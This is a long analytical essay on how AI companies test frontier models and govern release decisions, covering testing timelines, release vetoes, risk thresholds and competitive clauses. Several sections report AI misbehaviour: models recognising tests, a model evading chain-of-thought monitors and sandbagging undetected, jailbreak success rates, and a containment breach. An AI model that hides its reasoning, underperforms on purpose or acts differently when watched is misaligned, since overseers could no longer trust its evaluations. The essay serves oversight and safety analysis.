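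The rule also assumes that tests are a random sample of real use, but they almost never are. Many are harder than real use, so the true failure rate may be well below the bound. Others are near copies of each other, and reviewers may learn little more from a thousand rewordings of one question than from a dozen. Attackers also don't behave like a random sample of users, because they keep trying. At the 99.79% resistance to prompt injection that OpenAI reported, about one attack in 476 succeeds. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 330 attempts and an 88% chance after 1,000.

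### How long the testers get

Some faults take time to find, and two newspaper reports suggested that OpenAI was allowing less time for testing. In one of them, published in July 2024, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date its leaders had already set. Employees said that invitations to the launch party went out before the testing began. A member of the team responsible for the tests acknowledged that the schedule had been tight but said that the week was enough. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

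In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

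Automation partly answers the complaint. In an afternoon, a computer can run a set of questions that would once have taken a team weeks. Automation helps less with work that depends on a person trying an idea and then coming up with a better one, and the slow discoveries in GPT-4 sound like that kind of work.

By late 2026, at least one outside tester had weeks to examine a model before its release. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI sent new launch candidates on November 6, SecureBio finished its report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. The 22 days from first access to release were far longer than the worst cases of 2025 but far shorter than the six months for GPT-4. OpenAI had time to fix the fault that SecureBio reported. But SecureBio received the launch candidates only a week before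 its final report was due, and if that report had revealed a serious new problem, OpenAI would have had to fix it within four days or delay the release.

These dates cover one organisation working on one kind of risk. They don't show how long OpenAI's own staff had for testing, or whether testers at other companies had more time.

### When the tested version is not the shipped version

Developers often keep changing a model while it is being tested. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier checkpoints, which are copies saved during development, rather than on the final model. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it released.

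That may be so, but small changes can matter, as SecureBio's case shows. SecureBio says the versions it tested all shared the same underlying checkpoint, yet one rarely refused and another always did, which would have given reviewers opposite impressions. The change was an improvement, and SecureBio tested again afterwards. Without the second round, the file would have described a fault that no longer existed. If an equally small change had made the model worse after the last test, reviewers would have had a clean report that was no longer accurate.

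Late changes are common because testing prompts them. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, so it adjusted how readily they refused high-risk requests. Mowshowitz reads this as only a partial fix. Companies don't always repair such a fault before launch. In the card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that the faster version had scored lower than its predecessor on a jailbreak test. It attributed some of the errors to faulty grading and the rest to an apparent regression on requests for illicit help, which it said it would "investigate for future updates".

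Testers sometimes deliberately use a version that differs from the released product. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes trials on a simulated company network that was designed with security in mind and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and warned that its results did not reflect their performance in public use. This is the right way to measure capability, as long as reviewers don't take the result as a description of the product. They also can't rely on a test with the safeguards on to show what the model can do once someone gets past them.

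The simplest remedy is to record the exact version and settings beside every result, and to repeat the most important tests on the final candidate. Identifying the version can be hard because names get reused. Google had to revise the labels throughout its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model it had called "Preview" was an experimental version from March 2025, and a newer version from May had taken over the name.

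### Models that recognise a test

Even tests of the right version of a model can give misleading results if the model behaves differently when tested. Researchers call a model "evaluation aware" when it shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. In the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI reported more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering.

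The two findings are more worrying together than separately. OpenAI looks for test awareness largely by searching the chain of thought for passages where the model considers how it will be graded or monitored. This method would miss a model that recognised a test but didn't write that down. Six days after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's card to stress that it was measuring only awareness the model had put into words. The same card reports that GPT-6 Astra controlled its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected.

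OpenAI found signs that models recognise tests, but this doesn't prove pretence, because a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. Both GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and Mowshowitz argues that when tests are becoming more misleading, unchanged scores mean alignment is getting worse.

Test awareness also undermines the 3/*n* rule. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only 300 of 3,000 clean tests then provide any information about how it ordinarily behaves, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, a clean record is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and running more of the same tests won't help.

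One defence against test awareness is to simulate real work, as OpenAI does with its own coding tasks, because real work gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario does. Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model seems to be deliberately underperforming on a capability test, testers should find a method that overcomes this or else assume a cautious upper estimate of what it can do. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Even with these methods, reviewers cannot assume that a model that behaves well in a test will behave equally well in use. OpenAI made a similar point when it revised the GPT-6 Astra card, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

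### System cards that arrive late

The public sometimes gets even the summary late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without its model card. A Google spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that one was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not appeared. Members of the public were already using the model, but Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company regarded it as an experimental release.

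Google published a short card later that month. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, called it meagre. Bankston also worried about Google's plan to issue a fuller safety report only "once per model family", because versions adapted for purposes such as coding can behave very differently from the original model.

When a card is late, customers have to decide whether to rely on a model before they can read about its faults, and outside experts can point out a gap in the testing only once the product is in use. The delay doesn't prove that the review was also late. Google's reviewers may have had every result in March, and writing for the public takes extra time.

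The timing was better for the main releases of late 2026. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on the day the rollout began, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on the model's release date, November 17. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that model's public release on October 13, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the same date for the model's card.

A card published on time can still contain mistakes. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after release because it found that it had set up the original test wrongly. Outside findings can take longer to reach the public than the company's own. SecureBio gave OpenAI its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra before the launch but did not publish its account until December 2, 15 days after the model went on sale.

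## Who has the authority to stop a release

Several people and committees usually see the safety evidence before a launch, but their titles are not a reliable indication of who can stop it. A "safety board" may only write memos, while an executive with no safety role may be able to cancel the release.

A reviewer may have the power to advise on a release, approve it or veto it. The decision-maker can ignore an adviser's opinion or launch without one, but can't launch until an approver agrees. Approval falls short of a veto if the approver is one of the people pressing for the launch, or if one of those people can overrule or replace the approver.

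### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or anyone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk on the company's behalf.

The group can't block a launch by delaying its review, either. Under the Preparedness Framework, it can't "filibuster", because the chief executive may decide without it. This rule is reasonable, since a committee that never finished its work could otherwise stop every product. But it also means that a product can launch without the group's approval.

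The chief executive also appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Members serve one-year terms that the chief executive can renew. A chief executive who found a member too cautious could let the term end instead of dismissing them. It isn't publicly known whether this has happened, but members who know it could happen have a reason to soften their advice.

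Under OpenAI's rules for dangerous models, a model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. The advisory group assesses whether the safeguards meet this requirement, but the chief executive can reject its conclusion.

OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified the safeguards such a model would need. In a single post on September 1, 2026, it announced that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, described Astra's safeguards, and judged them sufficient for release. The promise probably had some effect, since OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. But OpenAI was setting the standard and deciding whether it had met it at almost the same time. Not For Private Gain (2026),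 a campaign by lawyers and advocates who monitor OpenAI's commitments as a nonprofit, complained that the company was improvising safeguards it should have specified in advance.

Neither the post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out with the model two days later, identifies who made the judgement. Both use "we" throughout and don't mention the advisory group or the chief executive, so readers can't tell from them whether the launch followed the group's advice.

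### The committee that can halt a launch

The Safety and Security Committee is the body at OpenAI most likely to have the power to stop a release over safety concerns. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI said that the committee would, "along with the full board", have authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. It was unclear from this wording whether the committee could act alone.

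OpenAI's restructuring a year later made the power more definite. The company wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. Because a nonprofit controlled the business, the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan, and they obtained a series of commitments in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main ones on releases:

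- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the launch.
- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.
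- The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

The committee's power to halt a launch that the thresholds allow is especially important because the Preparedness Framework covers few risks. In principle, the committee could halt the launch of a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, even if the model had no dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity. That depends on how OpenAI interprets "safety and security", which it hasn't publicly explained.

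On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes close to having a veto over releases, since the chief executive can't overrule it. Its main weakness is that it answers to the nonprofit's board, and a board can usually change the membership and powers of its committees. Nearly all of the nonprofit's directors, including Sam Altman, also sit on the board that oversees the business. They would have to warn the attorney general before reducing the committee's powers, but the public might not find out.

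The state agreements also aimed to reduce this overlap. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, were not on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, which appears to meet Delaware's condition. California's version refers to a "current" nonprofit director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

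For some time nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had ever used its power, and Kolter declined to say in an interview with Fortune (2025) soon after the restructuring. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" (quoted in Not For Private Gain). Kolter added that the committee's requests for information had also delayed models on many other occasions, and reported no pushback.

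Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee affects launches, but weaker evidence that it can veto them. He described requests that OpenAI complied with, so the testimony doesn't show what would happen if Altman insisted on a launch. The public also doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The two delays can't include GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

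The committee may also lack capacity, since its members are part-time and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any staff of their own. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature on its website. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

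Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal. The group's point about staffing is hard to dismiss, because a committee that relies on management for information can stop only the launches it knows to be dangerous. It isn't publicly known, for example, whether anyone told the committee about OpenAI's problems with containing its models before they broke into Hugging Face.

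### How other companies divide the decision

Anthropic gives the power of approval to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version of its policy, the officer and the chief executive jointly made the final decision on models that might have reached a danger threshold. They shared the decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The policy didn't cover disagreements between the two, so it is unclear whether the officer could block a launch that the chief executive wanted.

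The officer is also an insider. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder can resist pressure that would keep a junior compliance manager from speaking up, but also has more to gain from the company's success than almost anyone else.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board, but they don't approve launches. If they thought Anthropic was releasing unsafe models, their main remedy would be to choose different directors, who could then replace the chief executive. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

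Google relies on committees, and its 2025 safety framework named three that might review a model that reached a danger threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. DeepMind's own executives led the first two. Co-founder Shane Legg headed the AGI Safety Council, which makes recommendations, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Spreading responsibility across a committee may make it easier for a member to object but harder for outsiders to know who agreed to a risky launch.

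At Microsoft and Meta, executives decide whether a release goes ahead. Microsoft's 2025 framework requires staff who want to deploy a high-risk model to make a written case to the executive officers in charge of AI governance or their delegates. Meta's 2025 framework gives the decision to a leadership team. xAI's 2025 framework assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers but doesn't describe a separate body that approves releases.

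| Company | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Who chooses these people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Chief executive appoints the advisory group; the nonprofit's board controls the committee |
| Anthropic | Internal teams and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and the officer (2025 policy) | The board, through its authority over the chief executive | Anthropic designates the officer; the trust can elect most of the board |
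| Google DeepMind | Safety teams and the AGI Safety Council | An internal governance forum or council | Not specified | Not specified; executives led the laboratory's councils in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Staff who prepare the case for deployment | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Not specified; a board committee oversees responsible AI | Management |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not specified | Management |
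| xAI | Risk owners | No separate body specified | Not specified | Management |

OpenAI is the only company in the table with a published agreement that lets a committee outside management halt a particular release. Other companies' boards can presumably intervene too, since directors have broad authority over managers. But that authority doesn't require them to approve each model, and they can't stop a launch if they only hear about it afterwards.

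### The argument over a missing veto

When OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework in December 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that it gave safety staff no real power to veto a launch. The advisory group could recommend against a launch, but leadership could go ahead anyway, and the board would then have to step in to reverse the decision.

In 2025, Sam Coggins and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the second version, writing in their paper's title that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". They used affordance analysis, which examines what a design requires, encourages, allows or prevents. For a policy, this means checking what the company could do without breaking its own rules. They found that the framework called for testing of only a small minority of known AI risks, and that it allowed the chief executive to deploy systems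 with more dangerous capabilities than it normally permits. The second finding follows from the section on decision-making, which lets leadership make the final decision and lists no recommendation it must accept.

The method shows what a policy permits, which may be far worse than what the company does. A chief executive who overrode the advisory group would risk resignations, leaks and lawsuits, and might never do it. The analysis also covered only the framework and came before the agreement with California, which gave the board committee powers that aren't in the framework. Under the framework, the committee has only "visibility" into OpenAI's processes and can review decisions, but the power to reverse them belongs to the full board.

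Not For Private Gain makes a related complaint about what the law can enforce. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU rules. California can penalize OpenAI for violating this document, but the campaigners say it omits several promises in the Preparedness Framework, including the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. If they are right, even the group's advisory role depends largely on OpenAI's willingness to keep it.

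Defenders of executive control reply to these criticisms that somebody accountable has to decide. A safety committee with a veto answers for accidents but not for lost sales, useful products that never appear, or a rival's less careful model taking over the market, so it may block too many releases. An executive answers for all of these, and outsiders know whom to blame if the decision turns out badly. If the executive takes reckless risks, the board can replace them.

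Relying on the board's power to dismiss the chief executive is reasonable for products whose faults a company can repair after launch. It is a much weaker safeguard for a model that helps someone build a weapon, or one whose weights anyone can download, because a dismissal won't undo the release. Dismissal is also a drastic way to stop one launch, so directors may tolerate many bad decisions before they use it.

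OpenAI's history casts doubt on how much power a board gains from its legal right to remove the chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of those directors lost their seats. Meta's board has even less power over its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

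Even a real veto fails if an executive can declare that a review isn't needed, as Altman allegedly tried to do with GPT-4 Turbo. Mira Murati confirmed the essence of that account under oath in a 2026 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had told the truth about the lawyers' clearance.

### Reviewers who depend on the company

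Reviewers are more likely to object to a launch if the people who want it don't control their jobs. Some industries protect technical reviewers by giving them a separate chain of command, as American spaceflight did with its independent technical authority. In AI companies, reviewers usually work for the same chief executive as the product teams.

Management can also reorganise the people who do the assessments. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to an updated article, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whichever account is right, the advisory group depends on such teams for its evidence, and none of its published powers would let it stop management from closing them.

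Pay creates a less obvious conflict of interest. AI companies often give employees shares, so a reviewer may profit from a successful launch even without a bonus for it. The conflict grows when a company is preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI reportedly was in 2026. OpenAI's framework specifies how long advisory group members serve but not how the company pays or assesses them. Companies can partly address the conflict by rewarding executives for safety as well as sales. In 2024 Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on cybersecurity, though this is narrower than AI safety and doesn't remove their financial interest in launches.

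Owning shares can also discourage employees from criticising a company after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 25 people who worked on responsible AI in the technology industry. They found that companies' stated principles often had little connection with what product teams did. Many of the interviewees had no authority to require changes and had to persuade each team to cooperate.

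The interviewees described three obstacles. Product launches took priority over ethics, the harms they worried about were hard to express in the metrics that companies use to set goals and reward staff, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they needed to get anything done. As a result, raising a problem became personally risky, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds.

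In a 2023 study, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who worked on software and interviewed 21 of them about ethical concerns at work. Whether people felt able to act on a concern depended partly on their power within the organisation and on how badly they needed the job. Someone whose visa depended on an employer, for example, had more to lose by objecting.

Both studies rely on what workers told interviewers, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part. They also describe companies before most current release procedures existed. Ali's interviewees would probably have had more influence if a launch had required their signature, but they would still have been vulnerable to a reorganisation or a manager's resentment.

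Companies have added some protections since then. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the Preparedness Framework and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with highly sensitive information left out. This makes it harder for leadership to override the group in secret. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised anonymous reporting and ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

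Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has protected employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. It doesn't cover reports to everyone a safety researcher might want to tell, such as a private organisation that tests models.

These protections are largely untested. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, alleging that it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). A lawsuit of this kind can take years.

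### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On October 8, the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, they addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal council.

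OpenAI responded the next day, saying an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company called this a breach of trust and insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't publicly explain what information they had shared or which policies they had broken.

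The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but had given him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had published a detailed report in late August.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

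The letter also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. The three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company, and to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models.

The two accounts could both be partly true. A company has to be able to punish leaks, and researchers can break a confidentiality rule while trying to improve safety. But a company can also enforce a real rule more harshly against people whose work embarrasses it. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without the messages or the findings of the investigation.

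Neither account suggests that the three had tried to stop a particular launch, so this is not a case of executives overriding a veto. It could still harm release decisions indirectly, because the advisory group and the board committee can act only on what staff and outside evaluators tell them. If employees believe that a badly judged conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, some will say less, and the people who can halt a release may not learn of reasons to do so.

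## How safety is weighed against other aims

The person or committee that decides on a launch must also decide how much a bad safety result counts. For a handful of catastrophic risks, AI companies have published rules that read like must-meet criteria. Most other faults have no such rule, and the decision-makers weigh them against the benefits of launching.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two danger levels, High and Critical, which require safeguards at different stages. A model at the High level could make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and it needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

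OpenAI's obligations at the High level depend on the risk. For biological and chemical weapons, it must protect the model from theft and, before releasing it to outsiders, guard against misuse. For cyberattacks, before employees use the model on a large scale, OpenAI must also guard against the model itself misbehaving, since a model that is good at hacking might get around the company's own controls. For AI self-improvement, the only specific requirement is security. At the Critical level, for any of the three risks, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards.

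OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but doesn't define that standard with a number. It gives examples of safeguards for the High level, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and limiting access to trusted customers, but warns that they are not a definitive checklist. It gives no examples for the Critical level.

When OpenAI introduced this version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing risk means in practice (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A critic disagreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calling the High standard "super vague" and saying it was unclear how much assurance would be enough.

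Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, a filter stops 90% of the harmful answers that get through, and account monitoring catches 90% of the remaining attackers. If the three layers fail independently, one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If the same tricks get past all three layers, the figure could be as high as one in ten. The framework doesn't settle which estimate to believe or whether it is low enough, so reviewers have to decide both.

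A fixed limit would also have problems, because nobody can measure the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic well enough to compare it with a limit of, say, one in a million a year. Reviewers would have to guess at the inputs instead of the conclusion. But without a number, two careful reviewers can follow the same rule, read the same report and reach opposite conclusions.

### The wording at Anthropic and Google

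Anthropic's 2025 policy was more concrete because it described the attacker. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, it needed a set of protections called ASL-3. The released model had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the company's security had to stop most attackers who might try to steal the model. Reviewers still had to judge how persistent the attempts in their tests should be.

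The policy also required Anthropic to apply the stricter protections if it couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, and it took this precaution for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed those protections by revising the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to guard against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access to its systems.

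Before releasing a model, Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its assessments. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. In April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

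In ordinary English, an "acceptable" risk can be a large one if the benefit is also large, whereas "minimize" suggests reducing the risk as far as possible. The practical difference may be small, though, because the word "sufficiently" allows OpenAI to stop well before that point. All three companies firmly require somebody to make a judgement before the launch, but their rules are much less firm about the content of that judgement.

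### GPT-6 Astra under the rule

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so its release is the best test so far of how the rule works. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

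A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

The strongest evidence in the system card came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser, but the experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found flaws in an operating system and used one to gain full control within 12 hours.

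An outside tester, the security company Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven challenges in the top category. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a High rating, but it used its discretion to choose the more cautious rating, Critical.

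OpenAI rated Astra High for biological and chemical weapons. Astra exceeded the warning score on three of the four tests for that level when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, a cautious method that assumes the model could have answered correctly. It did not exceed the warning score on any of the four tests for Critical, but three of those tests were new, and OpenAI called their warning scores preliminary and difficult to set. Even when reviewers follow a threshold strictly, someone has to decide where to set it, and OpenAI based these scores partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

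Astra stayed below the High level for AI self-improvement. It solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which was below the warning score.

During development, OpenAI allowed work on Astra to continue only if it met the company's new security controls, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The instruction to halt all development never took full effect because OpenAI confirmed the rating and approved the safeguards at the same time.

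In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not do so in time. More than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" for training. OpenAI had not promised an update, but one would have let outsiders compare Astra with a standard written before the company had a reason to want a particular result.

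For the release, OpenAI made Astra harder to misuse. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially restricted the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also added monitoring that could stop the model if it seemed to be acting without authorisation. These measures used computing power and annoyed some customers, so safety did shape the launch.

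Safety had worsened in one respect, because monitors could less easily catch Astra underperforming on purpose. When testers told Astra to hide that it was doing this, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught no cases on a software test. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this unprompted, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

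The framework requires the argument for a High or Critical model's safeguards to hold up even if the model can undermine them. OpenAI argued that Astra evaded the monitors mainly when told to, respected restrictions better than its predecessor, and could not hide long, complicated reasoning. That case is reasonable, but it balances a known weakness against strengths elsewhere. A rule that looks like a strict requirement can therefore involve a good deal of weighing when a company applies it.

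According to the system card, the full, confidential Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's finding that the protections were sufficient. This wording suggests that the group and the leadership agreed. The rule delayed and narrowed the launch, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it could have stopped a launch that the leadership was determined to make.

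### When a rival goes first

All three companies have allowed for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also admit the change publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

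Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. The new clause about rivals was more important than the change to the "medium" limit. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI rated a model's risk after applying safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough protections could already count as medium.

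The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. They may also do harm by driving customers to the less careful company. Because each company must keep stronger safeguards than the rival it is responding to, two companies can't use the clause to weaken their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other.

A single reckless developer can lower the standard for everyone else. If it releases a model with no protections, a model with any protection is better by comparison, and the main limit left is the judgement about overall risk. Companies can easily pass that judgement when each is assessed separately. Suppose an unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a major attack to 10%, and each later release with weakened safeguards adds half a percentage point. Every company can fairly describe its own contribution as small,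 but ten such releases would bring the total to 15%.

OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models in its routine assessment, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce when this affects the result. OpenAI did not invoke the formal clause in its September post on Astra, but readers can't tell whether competitors' models influenced the routine assessment.

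Anthropic's earlier policy similarly said that it might lower its protections if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google's 2025 framework said more generally that the company's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

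### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures were inadequate for its models' abilities. It removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new policy separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain regardless of what others do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry.

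Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped to make the same rules apply to everyone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to TIME, the company would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

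Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that the change was understandable but worrying, because without clear thresholds danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

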